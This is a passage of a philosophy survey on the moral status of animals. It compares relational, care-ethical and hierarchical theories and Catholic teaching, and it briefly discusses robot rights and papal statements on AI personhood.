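Hursthouse's reason for rescuing her cat from a fire is that she has taken responsibility for it. That reason would not apply to the cat next door, even though it could suffer just as much. Parents likewise owe their own children meals and schooling that they do not owe to other people's children. Relational theories hold that what we owe a being depends on our relationship with it as well as on what it can feel or think.

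The claim that obligations depend on relationships could mean that relationships add to what we owe beings that already have moral standing, which Regan could accept. It could also mean that relationships give a being its moral standing, which is a much more radical claim because a being with no relationships might then not count.

### Noddings on meeting an animal

Care ethics puts caring for particular others, and the feelings this involves, at the centre of morality. Nel Noddings gave an influential early account in *Caring* (1984). She distrusts moral principles, partly because people who hold them can feel entitled to mistreat those who don't. She starts from our memories of being cared for and our desire to live in caring relationships. In her account, the carer gives the other person her full attention and puts her energy into their aims. The other person has to respond in some way,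 though a child can do this just by happily pursuing its own projects. Noddings thinks there is no obligation to care where no response is possible.

Animals can respond up to a point. When a creature writhes or pants, we feel that we must do something, and we can see when its pain eases. Noddings concludes that we must not hurt animals without justification and must relieve pain where we can detect it. She says she agrees entirely with Singer about this. Their agreement is better evidence than Singer's agreement with Rowlands or Korsgaard, because Noddings starts from human feeling rather than a principle about equal interests.

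For Noddings, obligations beyond not causing pain depend on each person's history with animals. She has loved cats and been loved by them, so she thinks she cannot ethically drive away a hungry stray. She has never had a relationship with a rat. She would not torture one, and so hesitates to use poison, but she would shoot it cleanly. Someone who had never kept a cat might owe the stray no more than Noddings owes the rat. She quotes a farmers' saying, "If you are going to eat it, don't name it", and thinks that naming an animal and then eating it is a kind of betrayal.

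Noddings allows people to raise animals for food if the animals do not die in pain or terror, and she accepts painful experiments when there is no other way to relieve human suffering. Her main argument about meat is that vegetarianism would not save animals, because if everyone gave up meat, there would be no room for large farm animals except in a few preserves and zoos. She also criticises utilitarians for treating animals as interchangeable members of a large group, when she thinks ethics is about how we meet a particular other. By that standard, her argument about meat is weak, because it relies on how many farm animals there would be rather than on how we should meet a particular one.

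### Donovan and Adams on animals nobody meets

Josephine Donovan and Carol Adams developed care ethics into a case against the meat industry. Donovan shares Noddings's dislike of abstract theory, and objects that Singer and Regan rely on calculation or reason and overlook the circumstances of each case. In *Caring for Animals*, she adds that rights theory assumes a society of independent equals who mainly need others not to interfere with them, but most domestic animals need people to keep them alive. Donovan asks us to listen to what animals communicate and to attend to the political and economic systems that make them suffer.

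Donovan, Adams and other vegetarian feminists think anyone who listens to an animal will hear its wish to live, and so will refuse meat and other animal products. In *L'élevage et l'éthique du care sont-ils compatibles*, Pignataro (2019) contrasts them with care theorists who think farming could be a caring relationship if it stopped being industrial.

Noddings, Donovan and Adams agree that an animal's pain calls for a response. Noddings thinks the obligation arises only when we encounter the animal, while Donovan and Adams think we also owe attention to animals we will never meet, such as hens kept in sheds. They also disagree about killing healthy, well-treated animals. Noddings thinks a farmer can care for a duck and then kill it, though the farmer should feel conflicted. Donovan and Adams think that killing the duck means refusing to listen to what it communicates. Noddings demands a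 justification from anyone who inflicts pain but does not otherwise judge people who leave animals out of their lives, whereas Donovan and Adams condemn the institutions that use animals.

Donovan and Adams are right that our obligations to animals should not depend on encountering them. Palmer and Sandøe (2011), in *Animal Ethics*, report the objection that on a view like Noddings's, we could eat animals without concern as long as we made sure never to meet any on their way to slaughter. An obligation that people can escape by keeping animals out of sight gives the least protection to the animals that need it most. According to Metz, Noddings had dropped the requirement of an encounter by 1992.

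Their claim about killing is harder to establish. A pig that struggles at the slaughterhouse may be afraid of pain or of a strange place without also wanting to go on living. Farmers who know their sheep well may listen just as closely and hear no wish to go on living. To settle this, we would need to know what a painless death takes away from an animal, and we may not learn that by listening.

Engster (2006), in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare*, takes a position between these two. He denies that we have an absolute obligation to care for animals, but thinks we owe them all moral sympathy and can take on duties to care for some of them. Brelje (2023), in *More than Humans*, argues that even if care requires a response, as Noddings and the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay believe, some animals can give one.

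### A starving dog and a starving deer

Suppose you come across a starving stray dog in your street and an equally hungry deer in the woods nearby. You could easily feed either. A theory based only on capacities would seem to treat them alike.

Clare Palmer thinks we owe food to a hungry dog but not to a hungry wild deer. In *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (2015), she accepts that both animals have moral standing because they are sentient, and that harming either would be wrong. But harming an animal makes it worse off than it would have been without us, while failing to help does not, so she argues that we owe help only when we have a special reason. People bred dogs to depend on them, which gives them a special duty towards dogs, much as parents have a duty to the children they bring into the world. People didn't cause the deer's hunger, so they may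 feed it but don't have to.

One difficulty is deciding who owes the dog food, since you neither bred nor abandoned it. Palmer and Sandøe raise the same question about someone who finds a box of dumped kittens, and Palmer admits that it is even harder to answer for a sick feral cat whose ancestor was abandoned several generations ago. Her theory needs an account of when one person must make up for what others have done.

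In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that the political community has obligations to animals. Every sentient animal, in their view, has an inviolable right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit, along with political rights that depend on its relationship to human society. Domesticated animals are citizens of a society they share with humans. Wild animals are sovereign over their own territory, so people may not keep building roads and towns there. Animals such as city pigeons are "denizens", who have a right to live among us but do not take part in our schemes of cooperation. Donaldson and Kymlicka defend these political rights against critics in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013).

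As a citizen, the dog is like a child whose parents have abandoned it, and the state has to step in, whoever was at fault. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) list further rights, including health care, rescue from fire and flood, safe working conditions and retirement. They discuss Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg and Bill would not work with a new partner, the college decided to slaughter them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A sanctuary offered to take them at no cost, but the college refused because retired oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the oxen were members of the college community who had earned a retirement. Citizenship also brings duties, so people may train dogs not to bite.

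Bernd Ladwig objects in *Animal Rights – Politicised, but not Humanised* that animals cannot understand what citizenship is, and that their rights should rest on their interests. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot always understand it either, yet they are citizens. This is a good reply to the claim that animals could not be citizens, but Ladwig may still be right that citizenship is unnecessary, since a dog's hunger and its dependence on people seem enough to explain why someone should feed it. Citizenship does add an answer to the question of who should pay for the dog's care.

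Donaldson and Kymlicka see the deer as a member of a sovereign community, and they do not think that hunger in the wild shows that this community has failed. Wild animals have evolved to cope with food shortages. To end those shortages, people would have to control where the animals went and how they bred, which would turn the wild into a zoo. Putting out some hay for one deer is different because it leaves the animals' way of life intact.

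Small changes to the case bring out how the two theories differ.

| Who is starving? | Palmer | Donaldson and Kymlicka |
|---|---|---|
| A stray dog | Someone owes it help, but it may be unclear who | The community owes it food and health care |
| A deer in an ordinary hard winter | You may help but need not | You may help this deer, but nobody has to end the shortage |
| A deer cut off from its feeding ground by new houses | People owe it help because they caused the harm | People owe it compensation for the harm |
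| A deer after a natural disaster | You may help but need not | People should help if they can do so without undermining the animals' independence |

Palmer considers whether humans caused a wild animal's problem, while Donaldson and Kymlicka consider how helping would affect the animals' freedom. If someone invented a way to feed all wild deer without disturbing them, Donaldson and Kymlicka would lose their main reason for leaving deer hungry, but Palmer would not lose hers. Other theorists would give wild animals far more help than either theory requires.

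Climate change makes Palmer's distinction harder to apply, because humans now affect the habitats of many animals they never see. She accepts that this could create duties to help those animals, but she expects these duties to be weaker than the duty to a dog, since the effects of climate change are less intentional and harder to trace to particular animals.

### Diamond's fellow creatures

Palmer, Donaldson and Kymlicka all accept that sentience gives an animal moral standing. Cora Diamond thinks sentience is the wrong place to start the argument. In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), she points out that we do not eat our dead, even people killed in car accidents, whom we could eat without violating their rights. A vegetarian who cared only about suffering and the right to life should be happy to eat a lamb that a car had just hit, and should see refusing to eat a human corpse as mere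 squeamishness.

Diamond concludes that our refusal to eat people is one of the practices, like naming and burying them, through which we learn what a human being is. It is not based on their capacities. We hold a funeral for a two-day-old baby but not for a puppy, and comparing their mental abilities would not explain why. On this view, the argument from species overlap rests on the mistaken assumption that a moral difference between humans and animals would have to lie in their capacities. For Diamond, "human being" is already a moral notion, and its meaning comes partly from our having duties to human beings.

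Diamond thinks "fellow creature" is a moral notion too. Her example is a poem by Walter de la Mare that calls a titmouse "this tiny son of life". Seeing the bird this way means seeing it as company, as something with an independent life, or as a mortal being one might pity. Diamond says that people who see animals like this normally do eat them, but think they should hunt them fairly or raise them without ill-treatment. They cannot treat an animal as just a stage in the production of meat. She is a vegetarian, and would try to persuade others by pointing out tensions in how they already respond to animals. A family that teaches its children never to pull the cat's tail, and reads them stories about pigs before serving them ham, might come to feel uncomfortable. She compares this with George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he could not shoot an enemy soldier who was running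 while holding up his trousers.

An obvious objection is that a slave society also has practices that teach people who is a master and who is a slave. Diamond replies that even a slaveholder recognises the slave as human. He might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad for freeing his cows. This reply works only where the recognition already exists, and Diamond accepts that her approach is no use with someone who has no sense of animals as fellow creatures. Winther and Myskja (2024) explore what the idea implies for fish, which people have traditionally placed at the edge of the moral community or outside it.

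In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends the focus on capacities. He argues that neither belonging to the human species nor sharing in a distinctively human form of life is enough to give someone a higher moral status than any animal. Diamond's example of corpses shows that some of our moral concerns have nothing to do with anyone's capacities, but it does not follow that suffering matters only to people who already have the right concept of the sufferer. Someone who had never thought of dogs as fellow creatures would still have a reason not to kick a dog, because kicking it would hurt it.

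### Relationships as the source of standing

Thaddeus Metz bases moral standing itself on relationships. *An African Theory of Moral Status* (Metz 2011) draws on the southern African idea of ubuntu, often expressed as "A person is a person through other persons", which holds that people become fully human by living in community with others. Metz rejects actual relationships as the test of standing, because a hermit or a prisoner in solitary confinement would fail it. He instead makes moral status depend on the capacity for a communal relationship with us, so beings with more of this capacity have a higher status.

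A being can be part of such a relationship as a subject, if it can care about others, or as an object, if others can care about it. A hen could qualify as an object even if it could never be a subject. Metz thinks the theory explains why a bus driver who must hit either a mouse or an adult human should hit the mouse. He also thinks it explains why a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, since people can include that human more fully in their communal life.

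Basing moral status on a capacity for relationships, rather than on actual ones, gives the hermit moral status but also makes Metz's theory more like the theories it was supposed to replace. Flikschuh (2025) argues in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that Metz still derives people's moral status from properties that confer value. His test also depends heavily on what humans happen to find easy to love. An animal that suffered greatly but repelled us might have a low status, which seems unfair. It is also unclear whether only sentient beings qualify. Metz thinks so, but Coates argues in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status* that nothing in the theory implies this.

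Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a more radical view. Philosophers usually ask what a being is like and then decide how to treat it. In his 2010 article on robot rights, Coeckelbergh objects that we cannot reliably detect the inner properties that are supposed to matter, and proposes that we look instead at how robots appear to us in social life. In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel borrows the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that another being can call for a response before we know what it is. If so, a care-home resident need not find out whether a robot pet is conscious before treating it as a companion.

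Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's account describes well how people come to care about things, but it is a poor guide to what deserves care. A company could give a robot large eyes and a plaintive voice to sell more of them, while nobody sees the hens in a windowless shed. If what deserves care depended on how things appear in social life, the robot would have a stronger claim than the hens. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can reply that people should examine and criticise their relationships, but that would require a standard, and suffering is the most plausible one.

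In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (2023), John Danaher separates two questions that this approach tends to combine: whether an artificial being has basic moral standing, and whether it could be a real friend or partner. Some philosophers argue that when we are unsure, we should compare the risks of each mistake and avoid the worse one. Danaher accepts this method but insists that the comparison needs evidence about the actual risks. He suggests being sceptical about the standing of artificial beings and more open to the possibility of meaningful relationships with them. On his view, a person's bond with a machine could be valuable to that person even if nobody could wrong the machine.

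### Do relationships excuse indifference to strangers?

If obligations come from relationships, people might owe nothing to anyone they have never met. Noddings largely accepted this in 1984. She thought she had no obligation to a starving person in a distant country unless a chain of people passed the plea for help on to her. Many later care ethicists disagree. According to Palmer and Sandøe, these ethicists argue that we can feel sympathy for those we never encounter, so even distant suffering matters morally. But sympathy is unreliable, because it tends to weaken with distance and when large numbers are suffering. A person who felt none for battery hens would still need a reason to care about them.

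A better reply is that relationships add duties to a minimum we owe everyone. For Donaldson and Kymlicka, the minimum includes a right not to be killed for human benefit, so loving your dog does not excuse eating a pig. Palmer's minimum is a duty not to harm any sentient animal. According to the philosopher Ned Hettinger's notes on her book, *Palmer, Ch 8*, she thinks there may be good arguments for eating animals that had good lives and fairly painless deaths. Favouring one's own species can also be defended as an addition to what we owe everyone, though some philosophers make stronger claims for it.

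The reply deals with the objection about indifference to harm, but it works less well when strangers need help. Palmer herself thinks a theory that forbids harm and never requires help is incomplete, because it would let us leave a child to drown in a shallow pond. She answers that trade and politics now connect almost all humans, and that some people benefit from arrangements that make others suffer. But if the child came from an island with no outside contact, you should obviously still pull the child out, without first looking into the island's history. The reason seems to be simply that the child is drowning and you can easily help.

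That reason also applies, perhaps with less force, to a deer in the same pond. Catia Faria, in *Relationality* (2023), rejects Palmer's view that duties to help depend on earlier involvement with the animal. Palmer could still say that we owe easy rescue to every human and to no wild animal, but she would have to base that difference on something other than relationships. More plausibly, any sentient being in danger has some claim on whoever can easily save it, and a relationship strengthens the claim and decides who should act first.

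Relational theories are strongest at explaining why you should feed your own dog before a stranger's. They provide less independent support for the claim that dogs deserve moral consideration at all. Palmer, Donaldson and Kymlicka base that claim on the same premise about sentience that Singer uses. Noddings does not, but she originally limited most of her obligations toward animals to those she had met.

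## Hierarchical theories of moral status

Most people think a human matters more than a dog, even when both are strangers to them. Hierarchical theories support this belief. On these theories, animals have moral standing, as Singer argues, but humans have a higher status, either because their interests count for more or because they have rights that animals lack.

These theories disagree about why humans have higher moral status than animals. Shelly Kagan thinks moral status rises by degrees with a being's mental capacities, while Jeff McMahan distinguishes persons, who have a strong right to life, from all other beings. In Catholic teaching, humans have higher status because God made them in his own image. Bernard Williams reaches similar practical conclusions by defending loyalty to our own species, without ranking beings by moral status.

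### Degrees and tiers

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan summarises the case he makes in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He argues that the features that give a being moral standing, such as the capacities to feel and to pursue goals, come in degrees. Unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. People would then count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish.

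The weak point is the expectation that moral status rises with capacities. Some people understand politics far better than others, but every adult citizen gets one vote. Moral status might work the same way, with every being that can suffer meeting the minimum requirement for equal status. Kagan presents the link between capacities and status as a presumption, so he needs further arguments to show that nothing overrides it.

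Nozick discussed a simpler division in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a person merely to produce a better total. The view fits two judgments that Lloyd (2021) describes in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*. Many people think it wrong to kill one healthy human for organs that would save five others, but acceptable to kill one healthy rabbit to save five rabbits. The view lets us give the rabbit's pain full weight while denying that the rabbit has a right not to be sacrificed. Nozick doubted that utilitarianism was adequate even for animals.

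McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) develops a two-tier account of killing. McMahan observes that murdering someone with an extremely happy future seems no worse than murdering someone with a moderately happy one, though it would be worse if the wrongness of murder depended only on what the victim lost. He concludes that persons have a right not to be killed that does not vary with their prospects. For animals below the threshold of personhood, the wrongness of killing does depend on how much they have to lose.

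*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* sets out the objection that any such threshold looks arbitrary, because a being just above the line gets full protection while one with slightly weaker capacities does not. Kagan adds that animals have, to some degree, the capacities that give people rights. He therefore gives animals weaker rights instead of none, as Elmore (2022) explains in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*. On this view, a castaway may kill a fish to survive but may not kill another person for the same reason, because the fish's right to life is weaker than a person's.

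### Do we owe expensive cheese to mice?

Kagan's main argument against equal status concerns the distribution of welfare. Egalitarians want to reduce inequalities in welfare, and prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for those who have little of it. Other theories aim to bring everyone up to an adequate level, or to give each individual the welfare they deserve. Kagan thinks all of them lead to trouble if animals have the same status as people. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

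1. Even mice with good lives usually have much less welfare than people.
2. If mice have the same status as people, any of these distributive principles makes this gap a serious moral concern.
3. We would then have to devote a large share of our resources to small animals, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheese for mice.
4. That is absurd.
5. At least one of the distributive principles is correct.
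6. Mice therefore do not have the same status as people.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the third step. They compare spending ten dollars on a malaria net for a person with spending it on cheese for a mouse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the net produces twenty units of welfare and the cheese one. A prioritarian would buy the cheese only if the mouse's low welfare made its unit count more than twenty times as much as each of the person's. The cheese might also disturb the mouse's habitat, and we know little about what else would help the mouse. People can also remember past suffering and dread more of it, so a suffering human may be worse off than any mouse.

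This is a good reply for the world as it is, though Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that it may not work for the principle of bringing everyone up to an adequate level. But it depends on our being bad at helping mice, so the argument would apply again if someone invented a cheap way to make mice's lives much better. Brouwer and van der Deijl could then accept the conclusion, since they suspect that we owe animals far more help than we give. They point out that Kagan himself, in his first book, defended a very demanding morality against the objection that it was too demanding.

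Other critics distrust the intuition that helping mice on this scale is absurd. According to Elmore, Sebo objects that Kagan relies on intuitions about simple, idealised cases, where prejudice in favour of our own species is likely to mislead us. People may also resist equal status because accepting it would force them to change how they live. In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) compares humanity to an ancient Chinese emperor asked to give most of his wealth to his subjects. The emperor would have found the request absurd, but we don't treat his reaction as evidence against it. Ouyang thinks the bias is worse towards animals because they cannot protest or revolt.

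Elmore replies that a widespread bias need not have affected Kagan, who calls our treatment of animals a "moral horror". Elmore adds that animal ethicists belong to a subculture with entrenched ideas of its own. This is fair, but it gives each group reason to suspect the other's intuitions.

A better test would leave human interests out. Imagine a reserve where contented elephants have far more welfare than contented mice, and a warden could move resources from the elephants to the mice. If it still seems absurd to make the elephants worse off just to narrow the gap, human selfishness cannot be the explanation. But it might seem absurd because inequality between contented creatures does not matter in itself, which would be a reason to reject the fifth step but not equal status.

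Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, argues that similar reasoning undermines Kagan's own theory, and that defenders of equal status can use any reply Kagan gives. For example, suppose some people had minds like ours but lived happily for ten thousand years. They would have far more welfare than us but the same status, so Kagan could not appeal to lower status to explain why they don't owe us most of their resources.

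### Does it matter whose pain it is?

Kagan also argues that if a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, it seems more important to relieve the person's. Lloyd agrees, but thinks this is because the person loses more, not because of status. The toothache interferes with the person's friendships, work and other valuable things that a mouse cannot have.

To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines that a person and a dog each stub a toe. The pains are equal and fade quickly, both victims forget them at once, and the person was not doing anything in particular. Lloyd thinks that neither pain matters more. Kagan at first shared this reaction, but later told Lloyd that he was inclined to give the human pain more weight, though less confidently than in the toothache case. Lloyd accepts that the example does not refute every hierarchy, because differences in status might matter only when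 harms are severe.

Brouwer and van der Deijl raise a related worry that Kagan counts many mental capacities twice. Rich mental capacities give a person more to lose, which already favours the person in most conflicts. Kagan then uses many of the same capacities to multiply the importance of the loss. Where the capacities do not affect the loss, they seem irrelevant. For example, if a villain forces us to assign a fixed amount of pain to a human or an animal, and the victim will forget it immediately, it does not seem to matter that the human can appreciate art.

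Counting something twice can be justified. A prioritarian thinks that a poor person often gets more welfare from ten dollars than a rich person does, and that each unit of that welfare matters more. The prioritarian can explain the extra weight by the fact that the poor person is worse off. Kagan needs a comparable explanation of why being able to enjoy art makes an unrelated pain matter more. Without one, the view that equal pains matter equally is more convincing.

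### A few levels of status

If status rises with mental capacities, a person with an excellent memory might count for slightly more than someone with a poor one. Most people find this unacceptable even if the difference is tiny. Kagan tries to avoid this result with what he calls limited hierarchy, which has only a few levels of status and places all ordinary adults on the same level.

His reasoning is that moral rules have to suit the agents who will follow them. People could not reliably sort every creature into one of a hundred levels, so the best rules would use perhaps half a dozen. Kagan offers this illustration, while stressing that he does not know enough about animals to defend the details:

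- persons
- the most intelligent animals, such as great apes, dolphins and squid
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- middling animals, such as rabbits and cows
- lower animals, such as fish, reptiles and most birds
- the simplest animals, such as insects and spiders

We would normally assign an animal to a level by its species, because judging each individual would be too difficult. But there would be exceptions. If a vitamin gave a golden retriever the mind of a person, the dog would have a person's status.

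Ouyang objects that this makes status depend on who is judging. Suppose cleverer aliens can reliably use 100,000 levels of status. They give Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1, while humans give both of them 1. A doctor can save only one of the two, and Luka's future contains 1.05 units of welfare while Peter's contains 1. By human standards, the doctor should save Luka, because 1.05 is more than 1. By alien standards, the doctor should save Peter, because his future is worth 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, which is more than Luka's 1.05. Kagan would have to say that both standards are correct.

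A defender could answer that rules are for particular communities, and that a human doctor should follow human rules. That is plausible for traffic laws, but it is odd for Peter's importance to depend on how finely others can measure his mind. Ouyang also points out that future humans might become as discerning as the aliens, and under Kagan's theory they would then have to rank one another. The limit on levels gives people a practical reason to treat each other as equals without securely explaining why they are equals.

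### Humans who would rank lower

The species-overlap argument is a bigger problem for hierarchies based on capacities, because these theories would give some humans with severe cognitive disabilities a much lower status than other people. McMahan's account has this result for the right not to be killed. Lloyd reports that McMahan thought the account was worth accepting despite this result, though he later conceded that a critic's objections had force.

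Kagan tries to soften what his hierarchy implies for humans with severe cognitive disabilities. He thinks status also depends on the capacities someone could have had, which he calls modal personhood. A woman whose brain was damaged before birth could easily have been a person in his sense, so on his view she has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. He adds that the best practical rules might give all humans except the most severely disabled the same status.

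Lloyd doubts that missed possibilities can matter so much. He compares two equally poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market shortly before the birth, and the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but doesn't have a stronger claim to help. If nearly being rich makes no difference to what we owe these children, it is hard to see why a missed possibility should give one being a higher moral status than another.

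A different solution is to base status on what is normal for an individual's species. Lloyd replies with another invented case, in which gene editing splits humanity into two species. By chance, every child in the next generation of one species has a severe cognitive disability, while only a few children in the other do. If status depended on the species' norm, disabled children in the first species would have a lower status than equally disabled children in the second, which no one should accept.

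Lloyd concludes that hierarchical theories face a dilemma. Basing status on actual capacities appeals to the right kind of fact but gives some humans a low status. Basing it on species norms or missed possibilities protects those humans, but it is unclear why such remote facts should matter. Equal status for all sentient beings avoids the dilemma with a smaller drawback, since it gives no standing to infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. It may still favour people who have more welfare at stake.

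### What a discount does to large numbers

Even if these objections fail, a being with lower moral status still has some status. Suppose an hour of severe pain counts as 1 when a person suffers it. When a hen suffers equal pain, we multiply by a number that represents the hen's status. The multipliers below and the shed of 20,000 hens are only illustrations.

| Status multiplier | Hens whose pain equals one person's | People whose pain equals that of 20,000 hens |
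|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal status) | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 |

At a multiplier of 0.1, the pain of eleven hens outweighs one person's, and at 0.001 it takes 1,001 hens. One person's pain always outweighs a single hen's, but farms keep many hens together. For the pain in a shed of 20,000 hens to matter less than one person's, the multiplier would have to be below 0.00005. Hens might also feel pain less intensely than people do, which would lower the totals further, but that would be a difference in experience rather than moral status.

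The human interest at stake is also usually much smaller than an hour of severe pain. Suppose that a caged hen's suffering is 1,000 times as bad, before any discount, as a shopper's loss from paying more for eggs. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hen's suffering still counts 100 times as much as the shopper's loss. With a multiplier of 0.001, the two count equally. Kagan can therefore rank people above animals and still condemn factory farming. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he expects a fully developed version of his theory to require at least vegetarianism and to rule out hunting for pleasure. But the conclusion depends on the multiplier, and Kagan does not supply one. Someone who chose 0.000001 would also have a hierarchical theory, and could defend most of what farms do.

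The arithmetic also assumes that we may add up harms to different individuals. Scanlon challenges this assumption with an example in which a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

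Someone might similarly argue that no number of hens could outweigh one person in agony. The comparison is imperfect, because the hens are in severe pain and the viewers are only missing a match. A defender of hierarchy would have to say that a steep enough discount makes a hen's agony morally equivalent to a minor annoyance, which is easier to defend if the hen's pain is weighted at 0.001 than at 0.1.

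But a ban on adding up harms would not help the egg industry much, because it would also rule out adding up the small savings of millions of shoppers. We would have to compare one hen with one shopper, and even at a multiplier of 0.1, the harm to the hen would far outweigh the shopper's savings. Nozick's slogan leads to a similar result, because although rights would protect a person from being killed for the sake of hens, nobody has a right to cheap eggs.

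### Superior beings and the human side

In a hierarchy based on capacities, any beings whose minds surpassed ours as ours surpass a hen's would have a higher status than we do. If our pain counted one-tenth as much as theirs, at least eleven people would have to suffer the same pain to outweigh the pain of one such being. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but acceptable. Such beings would still have to give our interests real weight, just as our higher status does not entitle us to do whatever we like to hens.

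Kagan's answer is consistent, and it provides a useful check on the multiplier. Anyone who thinks 0.001 is fair to hens can ask whether it would be fair for a superior being to apply the same multiplier to them.

Williams would not accept a lower place for humans. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines that wise and benevolent aliens arrive and conclude, after careful thought, that the world would be better without us. He thinks the right question for a human tempted to help them is "Which side are you on?" He argues that our values are the values of human beings, and that "she is a human being" can be a reason for us in the way that "she is my sister" is. He does not claim that humans matter more to the universe, and the aliens could presumably be loyal to their own kind too.

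Critics compare this loyalty to racism. Williams replies that racists usually rely on false claims about the people they exclude, whereas favouring humans does not depend on any falsehood about animals. That distinguishes favouring humans from typical racism, but a racist who admitted that his victims were just as clever and decent as he was, and simply preferred his own race, would still be wrong. Williams's view is also more persuasive about whom to rescue than about whom to harm. Loyalty to my sister is a good reason to pull her from a river before a stranger, but not to take the stranger's kidney for her.

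### Catholic teaching on animals and machines

In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God and does not depend on how well a person can think. A human with a severe cognitive disability therefore has the same dignity as anyone else, so this hierarchy avoids the problem that troubles Kagan and McMahan. But its explanation will not persuade people who do not believe that God made humans, and only humans among the animals, in his own image.

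The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* allows people to use animals for food and clothing, and to experiment on them within reasonable limits if this helps to care for or save human lives. It also says that people owe animals kindness, and that causing them to suffer or die needlessly is "contrary to human dignity". Owing animals kindness sounds like a direct duty to them, but the appeal to human dignity could be Kant's view, on which cruelty degrades the person who commits it. Pope Francis came closer to the direct view in his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), when he wrote that other living beings have value of their own in God's eyes.

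The *Catechism* also calls it unworthy to spend money on animals when that money should go first to relieving human misery. This is Kagan's conclusion about the mice, reached without his argument. The *Catechism*'s ban on needless suffering could still have large consequences. If people can eat well without factory-farmed meat, the suffering on those farms looks needless, even to someone certain that humans rank above hens.

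Pope Leo XIV applied the tradition to machines in 2026. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), published in May, concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October, he told a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, that machines are tools and not persons (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). Quoting the encyclical, he said that AI systems do not have experiences or bodies, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. *Magnifica Humanitas* adds that they have no moral conscience.

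Leo XIV then criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or even legal personality. He warned that this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "an entity without a face". This argument is about effects on humans, so it would have some force even if an AI system had moral standing. It applies most clearly to legal personality, which a company might use to shift blame onto its software. A rule against tormenting a system that could suffer would not shift blame.

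His claim that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain is a different reason to treat them as mere tools, and it does not apply to animals. A hen has a body and can feel pain. If an AI system could ever feel pain, that reason would no longer apply to it either. On Catholic teaching, it still would not follow that the system had human dignity, but people might owe it something like the kindness that the *Catechism* says they owe to animals.

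## Agreement on cruelty and disagreement on killing and use

Catholic teaching and Singer's utilitarianism have little in common, but under both, it is wrong to make a hen suffer needlessly. If rival theories agreed this closely about everything else people do to animals, the case for animals would not depend on which theory is right. The table compares the theories' answers to five questions. "Split" means people who hold the same kind of theory give different answers.

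| Theory | Gratuitous cruelty | Factory farming | Painless killing for food | Harmful research | Helping wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Wrong | Wrong | Split over whether a new animal makes up for the death | Allowed if the benefits are large enough | Required if it reduces suffering overall |
| Regan's rights theory | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not required |
| Contract theories | Split: wrong on most versions, but not on Gauthier's | Split: Carruthers allows it, Rowlands does not | Split in the same way | Split in the same way | Split: required if the veil hides species |
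| Kantian ethics | Wrong | Wrong for Korsgaard; Kant's rules count against much of it | Split: Kant allows it, Korsgaard does not | Split: Kant allows it for important ends, Korsgaard does not | Unsettled |
| Virtue ethics and Nussbaum's capabilities approach | Wrong | Wrong | Split: Scruton approves, Hursthouse and Nussbaum want a serious reason | Depends on the purpose | Split: Hursthouse would leave them alone, Nussbaum might protect prey |
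| Care ethics | Wrong | Wrong, though Noddings at first limited most duties to animals we meet | Split: Noddings allows it, Donovan and Adams do not | Noddings allows it as a last resort | Unsettled |
| Palmer, and Donaldson and Kymlicka | Wrong | Wrong | Split: Palmer leaves it open, Donaldson and Kymlicka forbid it | Wrong for Donaldson and Kymlicka | Usually not required |
| Hierarchical theories | Wrong | Wrong, unless the discount on animals is very steep | Split: Catholic teaching allows it, some philosophers do not | Allowed if the human benefit is large enough | Less urgent than helping people |

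The theories agree most about practices in which people make animals suffer badly for little gain. Even a slight concern for animals, or for human character, is enough to condemn these. The last three columns cover cases that each differ from that description in one way. A painless killing involves no suffering, so its critics must explain how else death harms an animal. Research may save lives, so its critics must weigh those lives against an animal's pain. When a deer starves in a hard winter, there may be no person to blame.

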